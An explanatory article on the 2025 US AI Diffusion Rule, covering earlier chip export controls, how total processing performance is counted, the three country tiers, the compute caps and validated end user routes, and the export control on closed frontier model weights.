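# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: Country Tiers, Compute Caps and What They Measure

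## Chip export controls before 2025 and how computing power is counted

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation, published in January 2025, that governed how much artificial intelligence (AI) computing power suppliers could send to other countries. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped how much most of them could buy. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed AI models, according to its official summary. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them private. The US Commerce Department never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and formally did so in November 2026.

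"Diffusion" here means the spread of AI from one country to others. The rule assigns every country to a group and attaches a quantity of computing power to most of them, which makes it appealing to anyone forecasting that spread. Whether those groups and quantities track the real movement of AI depends a good deal on how export controls work and what they count.

### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

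The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, includes a list of controlled items, each with a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a seller needs permission depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

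An export licence is the government's permission to send specified goods to a specified buyer for a specified purpose. The licence requirement can also apply when someone moves the goods from one foreign country to another, or transfers them to a new party within the same country. Foreign direct product rules extend it to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. These rules are important here because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips.

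A licence exception is a rule in the regulations that lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. One exception from 2023, Notified Advanced Computing, covered certain less powerful data-centre chips and some powerful chips not meant for data centres. A seller shipping them to China had to notify BIS beforehand and wait 25 days while officials looked for a security objection. Sellers did not have to give notice when shipping the same chips to countries of lesser concern.

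Where no exception applies, officials review the application under a stated policy. A presumption of approval means they will approve it unless they find a reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial means they will refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Either presumption can be overcome, though for commercial planning a presumption of denial is close to a ban. Some applications get "case-by-case" review, with no presumption either way.

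BIS issued its main chip controls as interim final rules, which take legal effect without a prior public proposal. The agency collects comments on them and may revise the text later.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed controls on exports to China of advanced chips and computers containing them, and on certain items destined for Chinese supercomputers. The stated concern was military modernisation. In January 2023, BIS extended the controls to Macau, a special administrative region of China, citing the risk that goods would be sent on from there to the mainland (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

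The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a threshold of computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower connections for the Chinese market, called the A800 and H800. The H800 matched the H100 on the measure of raw computing power that BIS uses.

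A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection-speed test. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now fell into the strictest category. The rule also added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced circuitry in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have reached the same total by combining more, smaller chips, each below the threshold. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 therefore fell into the strictest category if its density reached 5.92. A milder category covered chips somewhat below these levels. Nvidia then designed another chip for export, the H20, whose TPP is just under one of the new cut-offs.

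The 2023 rule also changed which countries the controls covered. BIS now required a licence to export the most powerful chips to three of its existing country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). It exempted countries that also appeared on two lists of closer partners. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement applied to about 40 countries.

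Under these rules, a French company buying H100s for a data centre in France needed no licence. A local company in the United Arab Emirates, which belonged to group D:4, needed one, but its application had a presumption of approval. A buyer in China faced a presumption of denial. So did the Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese company, because BIS considered where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters as well as where the chips were going. This headquarters test applied worldwide, so the Chinese company's French subsidiary needed a licence too. BIS adopted the test after public reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad.

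These controls only partly covered third countries. Malaysia, for instance, was not among the 40 or so listed countries, so a Malaysian company could buy H100s without a licence unless it was acting for a forbidden user. For countries on the list, BIS judged each application separately and set no ceiling on what one country could accumulate. The January 2025 rule added such ceilings.

Rented computing was a larger gap in the controls. Export law traditionally regulates the movement of items, but a company can train a model on chips in someone else's data centre without taking possession of them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity was outside the regulations because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". By October 2023, BIS had named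 access to foreign data centres among its concerns and asked cloud companies to comment on possible customer-identification duties, but it did not yet regulate the rental itself.

The 2022 and 2023 rules did not cover model weights. They controlled hardware based on its performance, along with the software and technology for developing or producing that hardware. Weights are none of these, no matter how much controlled hardware was used to train them.

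Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip controls assume an ability to verify who uses the chips, detect diversion (the movement of legally exported chips to an unauthorised buyer or country) and prevent equivalent access through the cloud. The controls do not themselves provide any of these abilities. A record of what BIS permitted therefore may not show where the chips ended up.

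### Total processing performance

TPP began as a way to decide whether a single chip needed a licence. The Diffusion Rule used the same unit to add up chips across whole countries, so it is worth working through. The formula in the 2023 rule is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips usually process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the speeds comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

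Nvidia rates the standard data-centre version of its H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so:

**1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP**

TPP uses a chip's speed on "dense" data. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that many chips reach by skipping some of the zeros in "sparse" data, which for the H100 is twice the dense figure. When a chip supports several bit lengths with different TPPs, the highest one counts.

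The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Its advantage is larger and faster memory, which matters in practice but which TPP does not measure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that roughly matches this figure for both chips, with 12 million TPP equal to about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 TPP per chip.

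The GB300 is a unit that combines one general-purpose processor with two B300-generation AI processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of a single B300 at 3.54 times that of an H200, or about 56,000, so the whole unit has a TPP of about 112,000. Company announcements do not always make clear whether "one GB300" means the whole unit or a single AI processor, which changes the TPP by a factor of two.

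| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips per million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 0.15 | 422 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1 | 63 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 1 | 63 |
| B300 (one AI processor of a GB300) | about 56,000 | 3.5 | 18 |
| GB300 (two AI processors) | about 112,000 | 7.1 | 9 |

The H20 row comes from the same study, which found a 23.6-fold gap between the B300 and the best chip Nvidia could export under the tighter thresholds. The last two rows are approximate because Nvidia's ratings for the B300 vary slightly by configuration.

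An H100-equivalent is a quantity of TPP divided by the TPP of one H100. The unit is convenient, but it overstates the advantage of newer chips. The B300 reaches its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not natively support and which are too coarse for some kinds of work. Training a model with 16-bit numbers on a B300 yields less than 3.5 H100s' worth of computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues raise a similar objection to popular estimates of Nvidia's progress that mix bit lengths. They estimate that, at a constant 16 bits, performance doubled about every 1.4 years. At roughly that pace, a fixed TPP allowance covers fewer new chips each year, although it represents the same computing power.

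### Chips, remote access and weights

AI capability can cross a border in at least three ways. A company can ship chips to a data centre in another country. It can let a foreign customer use its chips over the internet, which export lawyers call remote access. Or it can send a trained model's weights, and the recipient can then run the model on any suitable hardware it has without repeating the training.

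Of these, chips are the easiest to measure. Ansari summarises the usual case for regulating computing power as being that it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers; and quantifiable. Remote access can be measured in the same unit, but it is harder to assign to a country. Suppose an American company owns 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, or about 158 million TPP, and rents all of them to a firm in Shanghai. This computing power belongs to Malaysia if counted by location, the United States if counted by ownership, and China if counted by use. All three counts are valid, so a forecast is ambiguous unless the count is specified.

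The unit is poorly suited to model weights, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A second copy in the same country adds little unless there are more chips to run it on. The sensible measure is closer to whether anyone in a given country can obtain the weights of a model at a given level of capability.

To turn "diffusion" into a variable, a forecaster has to choose a channel, a unit, a way of assigning quantities to countries and a date. For example, "the spread of AI to Malaysia" is too vague, but could be replaced with "H100-equivalents installed in Malaysia on 31 December 2027". The forecaster also has to specify whether the variable refers to what a government allows, what sellers deliver or what people use. A cap on licensed TPP limits what a government allows, but it may be a poor guide to deliveries or use, particularly if no one enforces it.

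### The dates of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and it took effect the same day, two days before publication (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it in the meantime (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

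The tiers and caps remained in the regulations for eighteen months after the rescission was announced, although BIS declined to apply them. They were formally removed by a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the US Congress's audit office, still referred to a "planned rescission". Some news reports, including ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, had treated the rescission as complete.

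## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries and capped computing power

The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips from about 40 countries to the whole world. BIS wrote exceptions and review policies that made the chips easy to buy in some countries, limited purchases in most and left them close to impossible in the rest. "Tier" is shorthand for which of these treatments a country got.

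The tier labels come from commentary such as the Washington think tank CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which compares the three groups to first class, coach and no ticket. The regulation itself has one list of favoured destinations, another of embargoed ones, and rules for all other destinations.

### The three groups

Tier 1 consisted of 19 destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

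Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China. BIS kept its existing policy for them, so license applications for any quantity still faced a presumption of denial.

Tier 2 covered all remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The rule changed more for some of them than for others. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates already needed licences, so the rule added only a ceiling on how much computing power the country could accumulate. For most Malaysian buyers, both the licence and the ceiling were new.

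The caps covered only chips in the strictest category, ECCN 3A090.a, and the computers that contain them, so an H20 would not have counted towards any of the limits described below. Most of the powerful chips that manufacturers did not design or market for data centres would not have counted either, because BIS let sellers ship them to tier 1 and tier 2 countries under a separate exception.

Buyers in tier 1, which covered 18 allies, could get any quantity of chips without a licence, but they first had to sign a certificate. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was therefore nearly right that "no restrictions" would apply to chip sales to these countries. In the certificate, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to a company located or based outside tier 1 without permission from BIS, and not to put them to a prohibited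 use. The buyer also accepted a restriction on training the most advanced models for outside customers. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

### The criteria for tier 1

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for the tier 1 list. The destination's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. The destination also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

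A few pages later, where BIS explained which countries could receive model weights more freely, it listed the same 19 names but gave a different version of the second criterion. The ecosystem now had to encourage uses of AI with "significant economic benefits", and BIS did not mention common security interests. The two versions test different things, since a country could have a thriving AI industry and a foreign policy that Washington disliked, or the reverse.

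BIS did not publish a score, a threshold or an assessment of any individual country under either version. From the criteria alone, a reader could probably have guessed that Japan was in tier 1 and Russia was not, but would have struggled to place Poland, Israel or India, which BIS put in tier 2. Tier 1 membership therefore reflects a judgement by American officials. It may correlate with strong export enforcement or a large AI sector, but BIS did not show that membership measured either.

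BIS set out no procedure for a country to move from tier 2 to tier 1, though it described how a tier 2 government could obtain a larger allocation by giving assurances.

### Where the buyer is based

Under the rule, restrictions depended on both a chip's destination and where its recipient was headquartered. BIS had used the headquarters test since 2023 against companies from embargoed countries, and it now extended the test to tier 2 companies.

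The tier 1 exception excluded any entity whose ultimate parent was based outside tier 1. For example, a Brazilian company's French subsidiary would have needed either a licence or approval as a validated end user (VEU), a status described below, to buy 20,000 H100s for a data centre near Paris. A French-owned competitor could have signed the certificate and placed its order.

It is not clear how BIS would have reviewed that licence application, because two of the rule's review policies fit it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, gives applications to send chips to a tier 1 country a presumption of approval with no cap. It also gives applications from buyers whose parent is based in tier 2 a presumption of approval, but only up to a country allocation. France, as a tier 1 country, had no allocation, and BIS planned to count chips by destination,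 so it is unclear which allocation, if any, the 20,000 chips would have counted against.

The same two policies overlap when an American company buys chips for a data centre in Brazil. The company is based in tier 1, which points to uncapped approval, but the chips are going to tier 2, which points to the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of questions and answers, gives some guidance on this case. It says that licensed purchases by a company without VEU status count against the host country's allocation, and it makes no exception for American companies.

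| Buyer's ultimate parent is based in | Chips going to tier 1 | Chips going to tier 2 | Chips going to tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No licence, no cap | Licence, small order or VEU status | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 2 | Licence (cap unclear), small order or National VEU status | Licence, small order or National VEU status | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

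The restrictions in the bottom row were the oldest part of the scheme and outlasted the rest. In 2026, BIS issued guidance that companies from embargoed countries still needed a licence despite its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance. That requirement predated the rule, and non-enforcement applied only to controls based on destination.

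The test makes it hard to give each country a single value. Two data centres on the same street in Paris could face different rules because they had different owners. Coding France as "tier 1" in a dataset is accurate for French, American and Japanese buyers there, but not for Brazilian or Chinese ones.

### Routes into a tier 2 country

A tier 2 country could receive chips in several ways, each with its own limit. Buyers could apply for ordinary licences, which drew on a quantity that BIS allocated to the country, or place small orders without a licence. A data-centre company could also apply in advance to become a VEU and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. A National VEU needed approval for each country where it operated, while a Universal VEU, which had to be a tier 1 company, needed only one approval to build almost anywhere.

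| Route | Limit | H100-equivalents | Counts towards the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| National VEU | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
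| Universal VEU | 7% of the company's computing power in any one tier 2 country, 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company | No |

The TPP limits convert to round numbers of chips. Every National VEU limit is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, which is almost the rating of one H100. At the same rate, the country allocation and the small-order limit are each within 0.2% of a round number of chips. BIS probably chose the quantities in chips and then converted them to TPP. The White House also presented the limits in chips, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, which reported its figures as 50,000 advanced graphics processors (GPUs) per country and 320,000 per National VEU.

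### The country allocation

BIS would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications for a tier 2 country until the country's total reached 790 million TPP, and a "policy of denial" after that. On paper, this policy was stricter than the presumption of denial that China faced.

The 790 million was a total for three years, so a country that used all of it in 2025 would have had nothing left for 2026 or 2027. The regulatory text in AGORA makes clear that BIS would count cumulatively from 2025, although in one passage of the preamble BIS described adding up the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", which might suggest a fresh allowance each January. BIS gave no allocation for the years after 2027 and planned to review the question annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

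Every tier 2 country got the same licensing allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents, whether it was as large as Brazil or as small as Malta. BIS did not divide a country's allocation among buyers, so one large early order could have used up most of it.

BIS called the allocation a limit on a country's "installed base", but it planned to count the chips it had licensed, using the quantities in the purchase orders that companies had to submit with their licence applications. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. Chips that dropped out of use through loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale would no longer count, which would free room for new ones. Read literally, "loss" might include stolen chips. A licensed but undelivered order would presumably count at least until its licence expired, usually after one year. The published running total could therefore have been well above or below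 the number of chips working in the country.

A country buying Nvidia's newer B300 processors would have filled its allocation with some 14,000 of them.

BIS gave no calculation for the 50,000 figure in the preamble. It explained only the allocation's purposes, which were to let users in tier 2 develop "any AI models short of the frontier", reduce the risk of diversion and encourage companies that wanted more chips to seek VEU status, with its security conditions. An allocation of 30,000 or 80,000 would also be consistent with those aims.

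A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100% if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. This brought the maximum to 1,580 million TPP, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. BIS would list these countries separately from tier 1, but the list was empty when it published the rule. The State and Commerce Departments could start negotiations over these assurances, and a licence applicant could prompt talks by naming the foreign officials BIS should contact.

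### Small orders

The small-order exception let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence. BIS said this was well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The exception was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, though its conditions did not limit it to them.

BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. However, an owner based in tier 1 could count its chips against the annual limit of a different company that would operate them. An American owner working with several independent operators might therefore have placed more than 1,700 H100-equivalents in a year.

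Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, since the exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country. They had to obtain a certificate that the buyer was still under its limit and send it to BIS within 30 days of shipment. Single shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, required advance notice. So BIS would have had some record of these chips, even though they needed no licence.

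According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 2025 press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, small orders did not count against country allocations. They could continue after a country had filled its allocation. The limit on small orders applied separately to each buyer and reset each January, and BIS set no maximum number of buyers.

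If thirty unrelated companies had each used their full allowance in a single year, together they would have received about 51,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the country could receive under license in three years. Ten companies using their full allowance every year from 2025 to 2027 would have received the same total.

### National validated end users

Data-centre companies from any country outside tier 3 were eligible for national VEU status, "with certain limitations". Each approval covered one country, so a company from the United Arab Emirates that wanted data centres at home, in Kenya and in France would have needed three approvals.

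The limit rose every quarter until the start of 2027:

| Period | TPP limit per company and country | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 million | 170,000 |
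| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 million | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These are totals, so a company with 40,000 H100-equivalents in place in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the second quarter. A National VEU's limit started slightly below the amount an entire country could license and rose to more than six times the country limit by 2027.

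Here BIS did give a basis for the numbers. It analysed how large a cluster (a group of connected chips working as one system) developers needed to train the largest models, and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It then set the limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to require. BIS did not publish the analysis, but moving the schedule back a year gives a rough idea of its forecast. The limit for early 2026 was 120,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that BIS expected the leading training clusters to be about that size in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected them to reach about 320,000 in early 2026.

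The limit corresponds only loosely to a single cluster. It covered all of a company's advanced chips in a country, whether they were in one building or at ten sites, and whether the company used them to train models or to run existing ones for customers. A company could also hold the full amount in each of several countries, with no cap on the total. BIS wanted to keep any one National VEU from assembling a frontier-sized cluster in one country, and the limit achieved that if the forecast was right. If clusters grew more slowly than BIS expected, 320,000 chips would no longer be a year behind the frontier.

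### Universal validated end users

Only companies based in tier 1 could become Universal VEUs. A Universal VEU could build data centres anywhere outside tier 3 under a single approval, after giving BIS 180 days' notice before the first shipment to each new site. Its limits were percentages of all the advanced AI computing power that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- at most 25% could be outside tier 1;
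- at most 7% could be in any one country outside tier 1;
- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

The preamble does not show how these percentages were calculated. The press release makes their purpose clearer. In it, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule kept the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Companies might not keep it there on their own, according to CSIS, because cloud providers look for cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives, and the countries that offer these are not always reliable partners for Washington.

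Take an American cloud company that owns one million H100-equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP:

| Location | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 50% | At most 500,000 |
| All tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

To have as much capacity abroad as possible, the company might put 250,000 in countries such as Japan and Germany and 250,000 in tier 2. It would have to spread the tier 2 half over at least four countries, for instance 70,000 in each of three and 40,000 in a fourth. In any of the first three, this one company would own more computing power than the country's whole allocation of 50,000.

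The limits are percentages of a Universal VEU's total computing power, so they rise as that total grows. If the company grew to two million H100-equivalents, it could have 140,000 in one tier 2 country. Once it reached the 7% limit in that country, it would have to add about 13 chips elsewhere, most of them in tier 1, for each further chip it added there.

A company that wanted to concentrate its chips in one country could do better with National status. As a Universal VEU, the one-million-chip company could have 70,000 chips in a country. As a National VEU, it could have 80,000 there from the third quarter of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. Universal status would allow more than that in a single country only if the company's total exceeded about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Universal status had other advantages, mainly that the company would not have to apply separately for every country.

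### Conditions on validated end users

Both kinds of VEU had to accept conditions that ordinary buyers did not. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Companies had to vet their staff and run a programme for detecting insider threats. BIS delayed the main requirements for data-centre, AI and personnel security until 15 January 2026.

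Reporting requirements were more detailed for VEUs than for licensed sales. Twice a year, a VEU had to give BIS a facility-by-facility account of its advanced chips, including any it had lost, resold, or bought but not yet installed. National VEUs also had to list their customers. BIS could inspect records on site.

An applicant for National status had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a nearby secure server. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a short enough delay shows that the chips are within a certain distance. Together with the inventories, these measurements would have given BIS much better information about installed chips than its count of purchase orders did.

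The supply-chain terms were aimed at China. A VEU had to show that it did not depend on advanced AI chips or specified networking equipment from companies based in tier 3. It could have no ties to the military or intelligence users that American export law restricts, and it had to tell BIS about joint ventures with tier 3 companies and about most investments from them. It also had to maintain a chain of custody while chips were on their way to a data centre, and it had to report any theft or tampering within 30 days.

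The rule is unclear about whether a company could become a National VEU without an arrangement between its government and the United States. In the section on applications, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a National VEU. Under the guidelines attached to the rule, however, a company in a tier 2 country is eligible only if its government has such an arrangement. If the stricter condition applied, a tier 2 company could not have obtained the largest quantities until its government had negotiated with Washington. If either government later withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status.

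### What one country could receive

A tier 2 country could have more computing power than its country allocation, the number that commentators most often attach to tier 2, because chips exported to companies with VEU status did not count against it. On its question-and-answer page, BIS gives the example of a "company ABC" that begins without VEU status, so its licensed purchases count against the host country's allocation. Once the company becomes a National VEU, it has its own allocation in the country, and its purchases no longer count against the country's. BIS added that chips exported to Universal VEUs do not count against the country's allocation either.

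Consider a tier 2 country at the end of 2027 in which BIS has approved three National VEUs. Two American cloud companies with Universal status, each owning one million H100-equivalents worldwide, have also built there. Thirty smaller buyers with separate owners have used their full small-order allowance in each of the three years. If every limit is used up, the country could have received:

| Route | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
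|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | Country allocation | 50,000 |
| National VEUs | 3 × 320,000 | 960,000 |
| Universal VEUs | 2 × 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Small orders | 30 × 1,700 × 3 years | 153,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,303,000** |

This is about 20.6 billion TPP, and the country allocation accounts for less than 4% of it. Government assurances could have added another 50,000 H100-equivalents. The example is generous, since it assumes that BIS approved every application and that the companies could find enough chips, electricity and customers. But even with only one National VEU and the ordinary allocation, the country could have had 370,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the supposed cap.

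Without any VEUs, the total would still be 203,000, because small orders were also outside the allocation. However, these chips would be much less useful for training a frontier model, because they would belong to 30 owners, none of whom could have received more than 5,100 over the three years. A National VEU could put 320,000 on one site. For the risk that concerned BIS, the size of the largest cluster mattered more than the national total.

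The 50,000 limit applied to licensed purchases by companies that had not gone through the VEU process. BIS set separate limits for companies that had, but did not cap the number of approvals per country. The amount of computing power a tier 2 country could accumulate would therefore have depended mainly on how many VEUs BIS approved there.

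## Closed model weights: the control on the most advanced models

BIS treated the weights of a frontier model as a separate export and controlled them more strictly than chips. A tier 2 country could therefore fill its data centres with chips and still have no frontier model to run on them. Officials would have started from a presumption of approval if a Brazilian company had applied to buy 10,000 H100s, but from a presumption of denial if it had asked for a copy of a leading closed American model.

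The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the rule's preamble why it was controlling model weights. Weights are files, so a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere, and nobody can get them back. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, such as those against helping to design a biological weapon, more easily than someone who only uses the model online. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, the rule was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under US export control.

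### Which models needed a licence

The new category, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single additions or multiplications). BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not set the threshold lower because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers also had models of that size.

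The notes to 4E091 include a formula for a simple model:

**operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training data**

A parameter is one of the model's weights. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to process the token, and about four more are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and needs a licence. With 15 trillion tokens, it takes about 9 × 10^25 operations and does not need one.

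If H100s run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, which is plausible for a large training run, 50,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in about two months. So a tier 2 country's ordinary allocation, which BIS meant for models "short of the frontier", could in principle have produced a model above the threshold, provided that one buyer had all the chips in one cluster.

Any later training counted towards the total, but collecting data generally did not. BIS made an exception for data generated by another model, because developers often train a small model on the output of a large one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the operations used to generate that data counted. If that model was closed, its own training counted too. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a small model, a quarter of them on unpublished text from a closed model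 whose training took 9 × 10^25. The total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the small model needs a licence even though its developer performed less than a fifth of the operations.

### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every country, including the tier 1 allies. The regulatory text in AGORA sets a presumption of denial for any user whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside tier 1. The preamble describes this presumption inconsistently. In one passage BIS applies it to every application, and in another BIS bases it on the destination of the weights instead of the user's headquarters.

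Tier 1 companies rarely needed to apply for a licence, because the licence exception that covered their chips also covered weights. They could keep weights in a tier 2 country if the building met the security standards for VEUs. An American developer could store its model in such a building in São Paulo and serve Brazilian customers from there, but it could not give a copy to a Brazilian bank or to the bank's subsidiary in Paris.

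Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Applied to weights, this rule could have required an American AI laboratory to get licences for much of its staff. BIS exempted permanent employees of tier 1 companies.

The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, a closed model above the threshold came under American law if its developer had trained it on controlled chips, which include Nvidia's data-centre chips wherever they are. A French laboratory that trained such a model at home could have shared the weights with a company in Tokyo under the exception, but sharing them with a company in Mumbai would have required an American licence, with a presumption of denial. A developer could stay outside the rule only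 by avoiding controlled chips from the start, since finishing the training on other chips did not exempt the model.

### The moving threshold

BIS did not want to restrict a closed model if anyone could download something just as good. It therefore let the threshold rise with the best open model. National Law Review describes the scale as one that can "float upwards". The procedure in the notes to 4E091 has several steps:

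1. Find the most advanced model with published weights, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt any closed model that took fewer operations than that.
4. Never lower the number when training methods improve.

The original threshold of 10^26 operations remained as a floor. Suppose three hypothetical closed models, A, B and C, took 1.2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 training operations respectively.

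| What happens | Operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold | Models that need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule begins | 0.4 | 1 | A, B, C |
| A company publishes a stronger open model | 1.5 | 1.5 | B, C |
| Researchers publish a cheaper training method | 0.8 | 1.5 | B, C |
| A company publishes a much stronger open model | 3 | 3 | C |

In the third row, the rule against lowering the number protects exporters. Without it, model A would have needed a licence again because of somebody else's research.

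However, an open release does not always move the threshold. The threshold depends on how much computation the model's capability requires, so an excellent open model that needs little computation to train may leave it at 10^26 operations. A closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then still need a licence, even if the open model was better. In the preamble, BIS described the exemption more generously, as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, and reasoned that nobody would bother to steal those. The regulation's test is based on operations, and the two tests can give opposite results.

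An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide. The regulation did not name the benchmarks.

### Training, storing and running models abroad

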